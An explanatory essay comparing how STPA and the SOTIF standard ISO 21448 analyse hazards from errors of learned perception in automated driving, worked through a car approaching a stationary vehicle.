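# How STPA and SOTIF Hazard Analysis Cover the Errors of Learned Perception

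## What hazard analysis is and what learned perception does

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which engineers work out, before any accident has happened, how a system could cause harm. They do it while the design can still change, and turn their findings into requirements, redesigns and tests. The older methods mostly look for parts that can break. But a self-driving car can hit something even when every part works, because it perceives the road using software that learned from examples and is sometimes wrong.

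Two methods address accidents of this kind. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a search for unsafe commands in a system's control loops and for their causes. The other comes from the standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means freedom from unreasonable risk due to functional insufficiencies, which are specifications or levels of performance that are inadequate although nothing has malfunctioned.

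### Losses, hazards and failures

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything unacceptable to a system's stakeholders, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle, an abandoned mission, or a leak of sensitive data. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. In the handbook's example, whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear power plant kills anyone depends on the wind and the location of the nearest town, which the plant's engineers can't control. The release is the hazard because the engineers can control it, and it is still a hazard when the wind blows away from the town.

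A failure occurs when a part stops doing what its specification requires. It can cause a hazard, but it is not itself a hazard. Listing "brake failure" as a hazard is a common beginner's mistake, according to Leveson and Thomas. The hazard is that the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles, whatever the reason. This distinction changes what people look for. An analyst who starts from "brake failure" will think about leaks and worn pads, while starting from "does not keep a safe distance" forces the analyst to consider the case in which the brakes were fine but never received a command to brake.

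The car industry's standards use "hazard" a little differently. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) explains that in these standards a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the potential of colliding with an object, and arises from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, such as not braking. Neither definition depends on whether a component is broken, which is what matters for perception.

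### From the sensor to the brakes

Czarnecki and Kuwajima base their case study on a simple driving situation, in which a car under software control comes up behind a stationary vehicle in its lane and should stop before reaching it. The loss to prevent is injury or damage. The hazard is that the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead, and the hazardous behaviour is that it does not brake, or brakes too little or too late.

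Between the stationary vehicle and the brake pads lies a chain of hardware and software. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical version, in which engineers build each stage separately. With the perception software split into its two usual parts, it runs like this:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record the scene many times a second. Each recording is a frame.
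2. The detector finds objects in one frame. Its output is a list, in which each entry has a position, a size and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian".
3. The tracker links the detections over time, so that forty entries in forty frames become one object with a history. From that history it estimates speed, and only here does the vehicle ahead come out as stationary.
4. The planner chooses the car's own motion, often after a prediction step that forecasts where other road users will go. For a stationary object in the lane, the right plan is to slow down.
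5. A controller converts the plan into a brake command, and the brakes carry it out.

Each stage uses the output of the stage before it. If the detector keeps missing the stationary vehicle, the tracker has no detections to link, the planner computes a path through a lane that appears empty in its input, and the brakes correctly stay off. Investigators inspecting the wreck would find a working camera, a tracker and a planner that followed their specifications, and brakes that would have worked if commanded.

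Some cars no longer have this chain. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a shift, which they consider decisive by 2024–2025, towards end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network, trained as a whole, turns sensor data into steering and acceleration commands. One motive for the shift is that, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers of separate perception modules may optimise detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) points out that some end-to-end systems still learn object detection as a side task. In those that do not, no stage has to produce a list of objects, so there may be no clear answer to whether the car "missed" the stationary vehicle, though one can still ask whether it braked.

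### How a detector learns, and how it errs

Developers train a vehicle detector on a large set of labelled images rather than writing rules for what a car looks like from behind. Annotators draw a box around every vehicle in the images and give it a label. These labels serve as ground truth, the record of what was really there. The detector is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds an image to the network, measures how far the network's boxes are from the annotators' boxes, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Machine-learning engineers call this difference the "loss", which is unrelated to the losses of hazard analysis. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the weights and test the network on labelled images that they kept out of training.

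Such a detector's response to a new image depends on how that image relates to the training images, in ways that no engineer specified. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list biased training data and incomplete datasets among the inherent limits of these systems. They also distinguish a lack of generalisation, where a system may react unpredictably to events that are new to it, from a lack of robustness, where it may behave inconsistently on nearly identical inputs. For example, an overturned lorry seen from below could expose a lack of generalisation, while a detector that found a parked van in one frame and missed it in an almost identical next frame would show a lack of robustness.

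A detector can make two basic errors. It can fail to report an object that is present (a missed detection, or false negative), or it can report an object that is not there (a false detection, or false positive). A missed detection can lead the car to drive into the stationary vehicle. A false detection may make the car brake hard on an open road, and the driver behind may run into it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list both rear-ending and being rear-ended as hazards of automated speed control. Detectors typically attach a confidence score to each candidate box, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold chosen by the developers. A higher threshold gives fewer false detections but more missed ones, so it lowers the risk of being hit from behind and raises the risk of hitting something ahead. A lower threshold does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, developers need a better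 detector. A detector can also find the right vehicle but put it in the wrong place, say ten metres further away than it is.

Counting any of these errors requires ground truth. Czarnecki and Kuwajima define perception error relative to it, and they note that prediction and planning have no equivalent, since nobody can look up a single correct plan. Annotators produce ground truth by hand, and if they miss a half-hidden vehicle, a detector that also misses it will be scored as correct. On the road there are no annotators, so the car cannot directly count its own misses.

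How much an error matters depends on the conditions the car drives in. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. Suppose a detector finds stationary vehicles reliably out to 80 metres. A car braking firmly, at 8 metres per second squared, from a speed of v metres per second stops in v²/(2 × 8) metres. From 50 km/h that is about 12 metres, so 80 metres of warning is plenty. From 130 km/h it is about 81 metres, without allowing for the software's reaction time or a wet road. The same detector is therefore adequate in town but not on a motorway. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a badly chosen detection range as an example of insufficient specification, rather than insufficient performance, such as a detection rate that is too low.

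### Accidents in which nothing breaks

ISO 26262 is the established safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles. It covers functional safety, which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour of the electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions include random hardware failures and systematic ones, such as a programming mistake that makes the software drop every tenth frame. But as ISO explains in the introduction to ISO 21448, the ISO 26262 series is based on the assumption that the intended functionality is itself safe, so danger comes only from deviating from it.

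Learned perception breaks this assumption. If a camera connector cracks on the approach to the stationary vehicle, ISO 26262 covers the accident. But a detector with a working camera can run exactly as its developers built it and still miss a white trailer in low sun. Nothing has malfunctioned in that case, so the accident falls under ISO 21448. ISO gives "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment" as an example of what the newer standard covers, and adds that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO's overview table assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448 alone.

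The boundary between the two standards is less clear than the table suggests. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, but defends having a separate standard on the ground that the countermeasures differ. Czarnecki and Kuwajima similarly argue that both standards cover insufficiencies of components, but that ISO 26262 does not yet deal adequately with those of AI components.

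STPA covers hazards both with and without a broken part, because its users look for any way a dangerous command could arise. Its best-known teaching example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. During the descent the legs unfolded as planned, which shook the footpad sensors within their design limits and made them send a brief signal to the computer. The software treated this signal as touchdown and shut down the descent engines, as its specification required, while the craft was still 40 metres up. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) reports that the lander hit the ground at 80 km/h without a single failed component. Leveson and Thomas trace the error to the software requirements, which did not mention the expected noise from the legs.

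The handbook also describes a 2012 landing in Moscow, in which a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers locked. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing, and the pilots, expecting them to deploy as usual, applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. The airliner's software had missed a real touchdown, whereas the lander's had registered one that had not happened. Neither system had learned from data, but learned perception makes the same two kinds of error, missed detections and false detections.

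Leveson and Thomas also object to how the older methods use probabilities. An engineer who uses these methods splits the system into components, gives each a probability of failure and combines the numbers. This works for a valve that wears out, but it requires failures to be random, and they argue that software failures are not. A learned detector is software, and with its weights frozen it will normally give the same output for the same image every time, yet its developers describe it by rates, such as the share of vehicles it misses. The randomness comes from the scenes that the car happens to meet, so a rate measured on sunny suburban streets is of little use for predicting how often the detector will miss vehicles on a motorway in fog.

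The two methods also differ in scope. The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and applies mainly to emergency intervention systems and driving automation of levels 1 to 5, which run from simple driver assistance to full automation. It excludes cybersecurity, and also functions such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted tests. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision. STPA is not tied to any one industry, and the hazards in Leveson and Thomas's handbook involve aircraft, satellites and nuclear plants. Someone building a ship or a warehouse robot can use STPA as it stands and can borrow ideas from SOTIF, though that standard was written for road vehicles.

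### Four meanings of "coverage"

The claim that a hazard analysis covers perception errors can mean at least four things, and an analysis can do well on one and badly on another.

Covering an error can mean that the analysis lists it. "The detector misses the stationary vehicle" is such an entry, but a weak one, because the car can usually make up for a single missed frame by braking slightly harder a moment later. The dangerous error is a miss that lasts until braking no longer helps. Czarnecki and Kuwajima mainly criticize ISO 21448 for lacking the concepts to specify errors this way.

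Or it can mean that the analysts have found the cause. Low sun may explain why the detector missed the trailer. The detector may have failed in low sun because its training set had few white trailers, and that shortage may have come from a decision about where to collect images. Analysts can stop at any of these causes, and the remedy depends on where they stop.

A team can identify the missed trailer as an error and fully explain it without knowing whether it happens once in ten thousand approaches or once in ten billion. Someone has to measure that rate, because the team can't work it out by reasoning about the design.

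The hardest claim to establish is that the list is complete. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods had found, and many more. This is encouraging, but they are proponents of the method, and a list can be longer than a rival's and still be incomplete. Thomas makes a stronger claim about unsafe commands, saying that the complete set will "fully bound" the safe behaviour, but he labels his chart of possible causes as not intended to be complete. These statements are compatible because a brake command can go wrong in only a few ways (it is abs, present when it should not be, mistimed, or of the wrong duration), so an analyst has some hope of listing them all. There is no such limit on the reasons a detector might miss a stationary vehicle. SOTIF allows for this incompleteness from the start. As Patel and colleagues describe it,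 the standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, one of which is for hazardous scenarios that nobody yet knows about.

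## How STPA treats a controller that believes something false

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model, which is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Older methods assume that a chain of events leads to an accident. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with an exploding tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure and throws out fragments. An engineer who thinks this way tries to break the chain, for instance with a thicker wall or a barrier around the tank.

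STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A controller, such as a pilot, a computer or a regulator, has to keep a process within safe limits by sending it commands and monitoring the results, and an accident means that this control was inadequate. Leveson and Thomas give the example of airlines flying whenever and wherever they like. Too many aircraft might arrive at Heathrow at 5 pm, and inspecting each aircraft on its own would not reveal the problem. Safe separation is a property of the traffic as a whole, so air traffic control has to manage it at that level.

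Thomas, borrowing from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, names four things a controller needs: a goal, the ability to affect the system, a way to determine the system's state, and a model of the system. He attributes accidents to the lack of one or more of these. A car that drives into a stationary vehicle may well have the right goal and working brakes but an incorrect model of the road.

### The four steps, with a stationary vehicle ahead

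STPA begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the running example, two hazards are enough:

- H-1: the car comes too close to a vehicle ahead.
- H-2: the car slows or stops without need in moving traffic, where the driver behind may hit it.

Analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from vehicles ahead". Leveson and Thomas advise against using "unsafe" in a hazard, because "the car is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify what to prevent.

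In the second step the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram with each controller above the things it controls. Arrows pointing down are commands, called "control actions" in STPA, and arrows pointing up are feedback. Here a driving computer sits above the physical car. It sends commands to brake, accelerate and steer, and receives information about the road and the car's speed. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, so the brakes may not respond to a command and the feedback may be false.

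Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. The driving computer is responsible for stopping behind stationary vehicles, so it has to know whether there is a vehicle in the lane, how far away that vehicle is and how fast it is moving. The design must include feedback that can supply these facts. The handbook usually leaves sensors out of the diagram until the last step, which will cause some difficulty in deciding where the detector belongs.

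The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context because the controller gives it, does not give it, mistimes it, or holds it for too long or too short a time. The table below applies these four types to the "brake" command for a car that is travelling at 100 km/h, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and has a detector that finds stationary vehicles at 80 metres.

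| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The driving computer does not command braking when a stationary vehicle is in the lane ahead | H-1 |
| Given | It commands hard braking when the lane ahead is clear and another car is close behind | H-2 |
| Given, but too weak | It commands only 4 metres per second squared when the stationary vehicle is 80 metres ahead | H-1 |
| Mistimed | It starts full braking more than 1.1 seconds after the gap has shrunk to 80 metres | H-1 |
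| Held too short | It releases the brakes after two seconds, with the car still moving at 42 km/h towards the vehicle | H-1 |
| Held too long | It keeps the car at a standstill after the vehicle ahead has driven off | H-2 |

By the braking formula used earlier, the car needs 48 metres to stop at full braking, so it can travel 32 of the 80 metres, for 1.1 seconds, before it must start to brake. At half that deceleration it would need 96 metres and could not stop in time. In the handbook's aircraft examples, such limits appear as "TBD", for engineers to fill in later.

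Leveson and Thomas insist that the context of an unsafe control action be the true state of the world. The analyst writes "does not brake when a stationary vehicle is in the lane" rather than "does not brake when it believes that the lane is empty", because the belief is a possible cause and belongs in the next step. They also keep an unsafe control action on the list even when there is a safeguard, such as a separate emergency braking system, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may not work.

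The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action or a badly executed command could come about. A command is badly executed when, for example, the computer commands braking but the car does not slow because of a hydraulic leak or an icy road. For an unsafe control action, analysts following the handbook consider a physical failure of the controller, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, and a false belief held by the controller. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure" or "delay", without explaining how they combine to produce the command.

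### Where false beliefs come from

A process model is what a controller believes about the thing it controls and its surroundings. In a human controller, it is a mental model. For software, "belief" is shorthand for the stored values that the control algorithm uses, such as the tracker's record of nearby objects.

Several false beliefs could explain why the driving computer does not brake for the stationary vehicle. Its process model may show an empty lane because the vehicle was not detected. Even if the vehicle is detected, the model may show it moving at the car's own speed, so that the gap appears constant, or put it in the next lane or 30 metres too far away. The computer may also detect the vehicle but wrongly assume that an earlier brake command worked, a flaw that Leveson and Thomas call common, especially where no feedback confirms that a command succeeded.

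The analysts then have to explain the belief. The handbook gives four ways in which a process model can become wrong:

- The necessary feedback does not exist. If no sensor measures how slippery the road is, the software may plan for dry asphalt.
- Feedback exists but comes late or never. If half a second passes between the camera's recording and the detector's output, a car at 100 km/h has meanwhile travelled 14 metres.
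- Feedback arrives but is incorrect, for example when the detector puts the vehicle in the wrong lane.
- Feedback is correct, but the controller misreads or ignores it. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's anti-skid function makes the wheel-speed signal drop to zero for a moment after landing. The automatic brake controller takes this to mean that the aircraft has stopped, and does not brake.

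When the detector misses a vehicle, the planner still receives a list of objects on time and in the right format, but the list is one entry short. The planner can't distinguish "there is no vehicle" from "the detector did not find one". Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that assume a default value when feedback does not come. They mention TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which starts up with values suited to an aircraft on the ground, although pilots can restart it in the air. A planner that works from a list of objects assumes by default that the road is empty wherever the detector finds nothing.

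In his doctoral dissertation, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) points out that a false belief may be dangerous in only one direction. If a train's door controller wrongly believes that the train is at a platform, it may open the doors in the wrong place. He argues that the opposite error may do no harm, so engineers can make the controller assume "no platform" when the sensors send no data. However, his table of hazardous beliefs also includes the opposite error, because a controller that wrongly believes the train is away from the platform may fail to reopen the doors on a passenger caught in them. Similarly, the car has no safe default at 100 km/h, because a false "clear" leads to H-1 and a false "occupied" leads to H-2.

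A scenario that cites inadequate feedback is incomplete until it explains why the feedback was inadequate. Leveson and Thomas show this with a brake controller that never receives the signal that the aircraft has touched down. They first mark the scenario with a "Why?" and then complete it with possible causes: a wet runway on which the wheels slide instead of spinning up, a filter that delays the wheel-speed signal, conflicting signals in a crosswind, and broken sensors or switches. In the car's scenario, the driving computer does not brake because its process model shows an empty lane, and the model shows an empty lane because the detector's list did not include the white trailer. The analysts now have to find out from the perception engineers why the trailer was missing from the list.

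### Thomas's revision of the last step

The handbook gives much tighter rules for writing unsafe control actions than for finding their causes. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, tries to fix this. Under the older approach, analysts start from an unsafe control action and search backwards for flaws that could explain it. Under his revision, they start with four broad scenarios, one for each part of the control loop. For "does not brake when a stationary vehicle is in the lane ahead" these would be:

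1. The input to the driving computer correctly indicated the vehicle, and the computer still did not command braking.
2. The vehicle was there, but the input did not adequately indicate it.
3. The computer commanded braking, but the brakes never received the command.
4. The brakes received the command, but the car did not slow.

Thomas writes a version of each broad scenario for all four types of unsafe control action, which makes sixteen templates. The analysts first look for a design change that would deal with a broad scenario as a whole. They break the scenario into more detailed ones only if they can't find such a change.

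Analysts hold the input and output of one box in the control structure fixed and ask how that input could have led to that output, first assuming that the box failed and then that it did not. Thomas demonstrates the no-failure case with the Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal. If the sensor had not failed, its output was what its specification required for its input, so the input must have been vibration above some threshold. An analyst can deduce this without knowing anything about the landing legs.

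The same deduction reveals little about a learned detector's input. Suppose the detector output "no vehicle" and nothing had failed. An analyst cannot work back from that output to the image, because the developers never specified which images must produce which bounding boxes. The image could have shown a white trailer in low sun, or almost anything else.

Thomas also divides the controller into parts, separating the interpretation of inputs from the resulting beliefs. This leads analysts to ask what the controller assumes when two inputs conflict or one is unavailable. He also applies the four types to beliefs. A belief can fail to update, update wrongly, update at the wrong time, or stop updating too soon or too late. For example, a tracker stops updating too soon if it drops a vehicle after five missed frames while the vehicle is still in the lane. If it keeps tracking the vehicle for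 several seconds after the vehicle has left, the planner may brake unnecessarily.

### Where the detector belongs in the diagram

To use these templates, an analyst must decide whether the driving computer's input was correct. For the white trailer, the answer depends on what counts as the input. The camera recorded an image in which a person might have picked out the trailer, but the detector left the trailer out of the list it produced from that image. The analyst can draw this in at least three ways.

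An analyst can treat the camera and the detector together as one sensor that outputs a list of vehicles. The missed trailer is then wrong feedback. The handbook's causes of sensor trouble include lost power, inaccurate measurement, slow response, wrong configuration, wear, unanticipated conditions around the sensor, and a sensor that was never able to provide the necessary information. Low sun fits the category of unanticipated conditions, and a range of 80 metres on a fast motorway fits lack of capability. Drawing the system this way also makes it natural to consider adding a second sensor, but it does not encourage anyone to examine what happens between the image and the list. The confidence threshold could count as wrong configuration, though perhaps only to someone who already knew about it, and the choice of training images has no obvious place among the handbook's causes.

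Analysts can instead place the detector inside the controller, so that the feedback is the camera image. If the image shows the trailer, the driving computer received good feedback and misread it. The analysts will then examine how the software interprets its feedback. They will ask what it does when the radar reports an object and the camera's detector does not, and why the detector responds to white trailers as it does. The second question leads to the training data. Thomas's sketch of a self-driving test car comes closest to this version. It has separate boxes for the sensors and the driving software, Baidu's Apollo 2.0, but none for a detector.

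Putting the detector inside the controller causes two problems. The list of objects is no longer an arrow in the diagram, so nothing prompts the analysts to ask whether it might come late, or to write requirements for it. It also becomes hard to judge whether feedback is adequate. In thick fog, the image may contain no trace of the trailer, in which case the feedback is plainly inadequate. In low sun, a person might find the trailer on a second look, and whether the image "adequately indicated" it depends on who or what is supposed to read the image. Two competent analysts could therefore file the same missed detection under different scenarios.

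The remaining option is to model the detector as a controller whose output is a command to the software after it, such as "treat this space as occupied". The third step of STPA then applies to the detector directly. The detector can fail to report a vehicle that is there, report one that is not there, report one too late, or stop reporting one that is still there. Analysts using this model routinely consider how long an error lasts, which matters because missing a vehicle for several frames in a row is much more dangerous than missing it in one. They can also draw the developers, who set the detector's weights and threshold, as controllers above it. Leveson and Thomas note that on some aircraft the manufacturer can change the software over the internet without involving the pilot, and an update to a car's detector would be a similar change.

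This drawing is wrong by the handbook's criteria, though. Control involves purposeful decisions to achieve a goal and is closely related to authority, so triggering a response is not enough. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but it is still feedback. The detector has no authority over the planner, which can be designed to disregard its reports. If the diagram shows the detector controlling the planner, the analysts may forget to ask why the planner kept the car at full speed based on one unconfirmed list.

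Leveson and Thomas answer that mistakes about who controls whom usually have no significant effect on the results. If analysts draw a command as feedback, they will skip it when they look for unsafe control actions, but they will find the same scenario one step later, when they consider what happens if that feedback is missing or delayed. This is a good answer to the question of whether to model the detector as a sensor or a separate controller. Thomas's dissertation strengthens it by defining four types of unsafe feedback to match the four types of unsafe command. An analyst who uses them will ask about feedback that stops too soon, and so about the run of missed frames, even after modeling the detector as a sensor.

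The reply does not settle whether the detector belongs in the feedback path or inside the controller. The two diagrams differ in whether an arrow is present, not in how it is labelled, and analysts are unlikely to question a channel they have not drawn. The handbook's practice of zooming in, or splitting a box into its parts, helps here. Its aircraft brake control unit starts as a single box, which Leveson and Thomas later split into an automatic braking controller and a hydraulic controller. Analysts can likewise split the driving computer into separate boxes for the detector, tracker and planner, so that the image enters the detector and the list of objects leaves it. Once both arrows are drawn, it matters much less whether analysts call the detector a sensor. In an end-to-end system that produces no list of objects, however, analysts cannot split the box this way, and the detector's work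 stays inside the controller.

### Which parts of the analysis can be complete

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". But STPA can find every way in which perception leads to a crash only if the analysts also find every context in which a command is unsafe, and every cause.

The claim about the types holds up well. The handbook doesn't set out the proof, but one can reconstruct the reasoning. A controller either gives a command or does not. If it gives an unsafe one, either no version of the command would be safe in that context, or a safe version exists and the actual command differs from it in content, start time or end time. This works only if the "given" type is broad, and Leveson and Thomas do include commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction there. The list's history is a reason for a little caution, because early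 applications of STPA did not include "applied too long". It became part of the method only in 2011, after the procedure in Thomas's dissertation had found hazardous commands that earlier analyses had missed. The argument also covers only the commands in the diagram, so a team that forgot to draw the steering command will not consider when the car should have swerved.

The dissertation introduces a table for listing contexts. Analysts choose the variables that matter, list every combination of their values, and decide for each one whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be. For "brake", the variables might be whether the lane ahead is clear, whether another car is close behind, and whether the road is wet, so the table would have eight rows. If there is a stationary vehicle ahead and a car close behind, braking hard and not braking are both hazardous,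 and the team has to decide which is worse.

Thomas used such a table to study a steam valve in a nuclear power plant. It had four yes-or-no variables, which gave sixteen rows. In seven rows, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, he reported that previous safety analyses might not have examined these cases for that valve. But the table is only as complete as the choice of variables. If the team leaves out whether a car is behind, braking on a clear road may look harmless in every row. Thomas concedes that the approach is "not infallible" for this reason, but argues that every method depends on someone identifying the relevant contexts and that it is better to do this explicitly.

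Learned perception raises a further problem that no choice of variables can solve. The context of an unsafe control action includes only the conditions that make the command unsafe. The colour of the trailer and the height of the sun don't affect whether the car should brake, so they don't belong in the context table and enter the analysis only as causes of the unsafe control action. A team could fill in the table for "brake" perfectly without listing any condition that makes its detector fail.

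The top level of causes in Thomas's 2024 revision is exhaustive in the same way as the four types, since the input either adequately indicated the vehicle or did not. Below that level the lists are open-ended, and several end with "Etc." The handbook's appendix on causal scenarios calls its guidance "almost surely incomplete" and tells readers not to use it as a checklist. Thomas suggests that the formal structure of his revision could allow mathematical proofs of scenario coverage. Such a proof might show that the templates cover every part of the control loop, but it is hard to see how it could show that a list of reasons for missing a trailer is complete.

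He also reports that in eight years of trials, on projects ranging from a Japanese satellite to software at Google, the new approach always found scenarios and causes that people had previously overlooked. These are the developer's own results. If the new approach keeps finding causes that earlier analyses missed, including some that used STPA, there is little reason to think that it finds them all.

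Most of this is compatible with STPA, which is not presented as a way to list every cause. The STPA literature describes the alternative, examining every potential flaw to see whether it leads to an unsafe command, as "hopeless for complex systems". It recommends starting from the hazards and bringing in people who know the design. The best answer may come from Thomas's revision, in which a team does not need to find every cause if one design change deals with the whole broad scenario. Suppose the car has a separate braking system with its own lidar, which stops the car whenever the detector's list omits a vehicle in the lane. Then it makes no difference whether the detector missed the vehicle because of low sun, white paint or an odd angle.

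This works as long as the backup picks up what the detector misses. If heavy road spray defeats both the camera and the backup lidar, they will miss the same vehicle at the same moment. To find out whether that can happen, the team again has to examine particular conditions and causes. None of STPA's four steps estimates how often it happens.

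## How SOTIF treats a function that is not good enough

SOTIF focuses on the conditions that come last in STPA, such as the trailer's colour and the sun's height. A team that applies SOTIF assumes that a function always has certain weaknesses, and that a weakness becomes dangerous when the car meets conditions that expose it.

### Two kinds of insufficiency

ISO (2022) calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. ISO's example is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits that sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as sensor range or computing power, that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way.

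Either kind of insufficiency can belong to the whole vehicle or to one element, such as the detector. The 80-metre detection range that is too short for a motorway is an insufficiency of specification. If the developers specify 150 metres but the detector often finds white trailers only at 60 metres, the detector has a performance insufficiency.

Both definitions depend on consequences. If a detector regularly misses vans parked behind a crash barrier, but these misses never contribute to hazardous behaviour, the detector has no functional insufficiency by ISO's definition, however poor its test scores. Until a team has established that a weakness can contribute to hazardous behaviour, ISO calls it a "potential" functional insufficiency. The team can't establish this by examining the detector alone, because it depends on how the rest of the car uses the detector's output.

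### From low sun to a collision

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. A scenario, in ISO's vocabulary, is a sequence of scenes, and a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, including the road, the weather, the light and everyone present. For the car and the white trailer, the chain from condition to harm runs as follows:

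1. The car approaches a stationary white trailer with a low sun behind it. This combination is the triggering condition. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that the trigger for a missed detection includes the missed object as well as whatever made it hard to see.
2. The condition activates an insufficiency of the detector, which cannot reliably separate a white trailer from a bright sky.
3. The detector leaves the trailer out of its list. ISO calls this an output insufficiency, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima call it an error.
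4. The planner treats the lane as empty and the car does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour.
5. The car could now collide with something, which is the hazard. Since there really is a vehicle in the lane, the failure to brake is also a "hazardous event".
6. The driver may still brake, or the vehicle ahead may move off. If nobody prevents the collision, harm follows.

In a missed detection, the object that helps trigger the error is also the one the car hits, but in a false detection the two are different. ISO describes an emergency braking system that brakes on a highway because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. Whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle triggers the braking, but a rear-end collision also requires another car close behind. A team therefore can't judge how dangerous the error is by studying only the sign.

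How ISO classifies the detector's weakness depends on the rest of the car. If the car relies on its camera alone, the weakness leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and ISO calls it a single-point functional insufficiency. If the car also has radar, the planner may still receive data about the trailer. A collision then requires a second weakness, such as software that discards radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges, and ISO calls the detector's weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

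### Malfunction, insufficiency and misuse

A malfunction and an insufficiency can look identical from the outside, because in both cases the car does not brake. An engineer tells them apart by comparing each part with its specification, and only a part that deviates from it has malfunctioned. This comparison is harder for a learned detector because its developers specify it by rates. A detector that meets a requirement to find 99.9 per cent of vehicles still misses one in a thousand, and no single miss violates the specification. ISO defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the technology's inherent limits. On that reading, occasional misses are part of the intended behaviour, and the team has to find out whether the car is safe despite them.

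Misuse means using the system in a way its manufacturer did not intend, and ISO classifies it by its effect. Direct misuse can contribute to the hazardous behaviour, so it counts as a potential triggering condition. For example, a driver might switch on a system designed for town streets while on a motorway, where its 80-metre detection range is too short. Indirect misuse does not change what the system does but makes the outcome worse, as when a driver who is supposed to supervise the car falls asleep. The standard does not cover deliberate abuse, which the 2021 draft illustrates with a substitute hand that fools the sensor for hands on the steering wheel.

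Misuse and insufficiency can also combine. ISO describes a car with Level 2 automation, in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and a camera monitors the driver for inattention. In this example, harm occurs only if one triggering condition makes the system choose a wrong path, another prevents the camera from detecting inattention in time, and the driver is inattentive. The second triggering condition also exposes a functional insufficiency, although it does not affect the car's path. ISO's full definitions cover this case because they include weaknesses that leave a system unable to prevent, or detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse.

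### Three missed vehicles

Low sun fits the definition of a triggering condition well because it is part of the scenario, it recurs, and an engineer can recognise it without running the detector. The insufficiency it exposes is less obvious. The glare may have hidden the trailer from the camera, which is a limit of the camera. The detector may have missed a trailer that was visible in the image. Or the specification may have been at fault for allowing the car to drive itself towards a low sun. The team needs to know which, because a better detector cannot detect a trailer that left no trace in the image.

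Suppose the stationary vehicle is a flatbed lorry carrying a boat, and the detector does not report it. The unusual shape is the triggering condition. If the specification lists the types of vehicle to detect and omits this one, the case resembles ISO's uncommon road sign and is an insufficiency of specification. If the specification requires the detector to find "all vehicles", the same miss is a performance insufficiency. Developers can therefore turn an insufficiency of specification into a performance insufficiency by writing the specification more broadly, without improving the detector.

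The hardest case is one where the detector misses an ordinary object for no apparent reason. Suppose it misses a grey hatchback for two seconds when the car is stopped in the lane at noon under light cloud. Cars like it appear throughout the training data, and the detector found a nearly identical one a minute earlier. In the introduction to the 2021 draft, ISO wrote that triggering conditions are necessary "in many instances", which allowed for hazardous behaviour without one. That reading is harder to support under the published definitions, because a note to the definition of SOTIF states that a triggering condition initiates the hazardous behaviour. The missed hatchback should therefore have a triggering condition too, even if nobody can name it.

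An engineer could satisfy the definition by declaring this particular image the triggering condition. With its weights frozen, the detector will normally miss the hatchback every time someone replays the recording, so the image reliably reproduces the error. Strictly speaking, an image is not a condition of a scenario, because ISO treats what a vehicle perceives as an incomplete and possibly erroneous projection of the real scene. But the engineer could instead name the exact scene that produced the image, with every car, shadow and reflection in its place, since ISO's definition sets no minimum level of generality.

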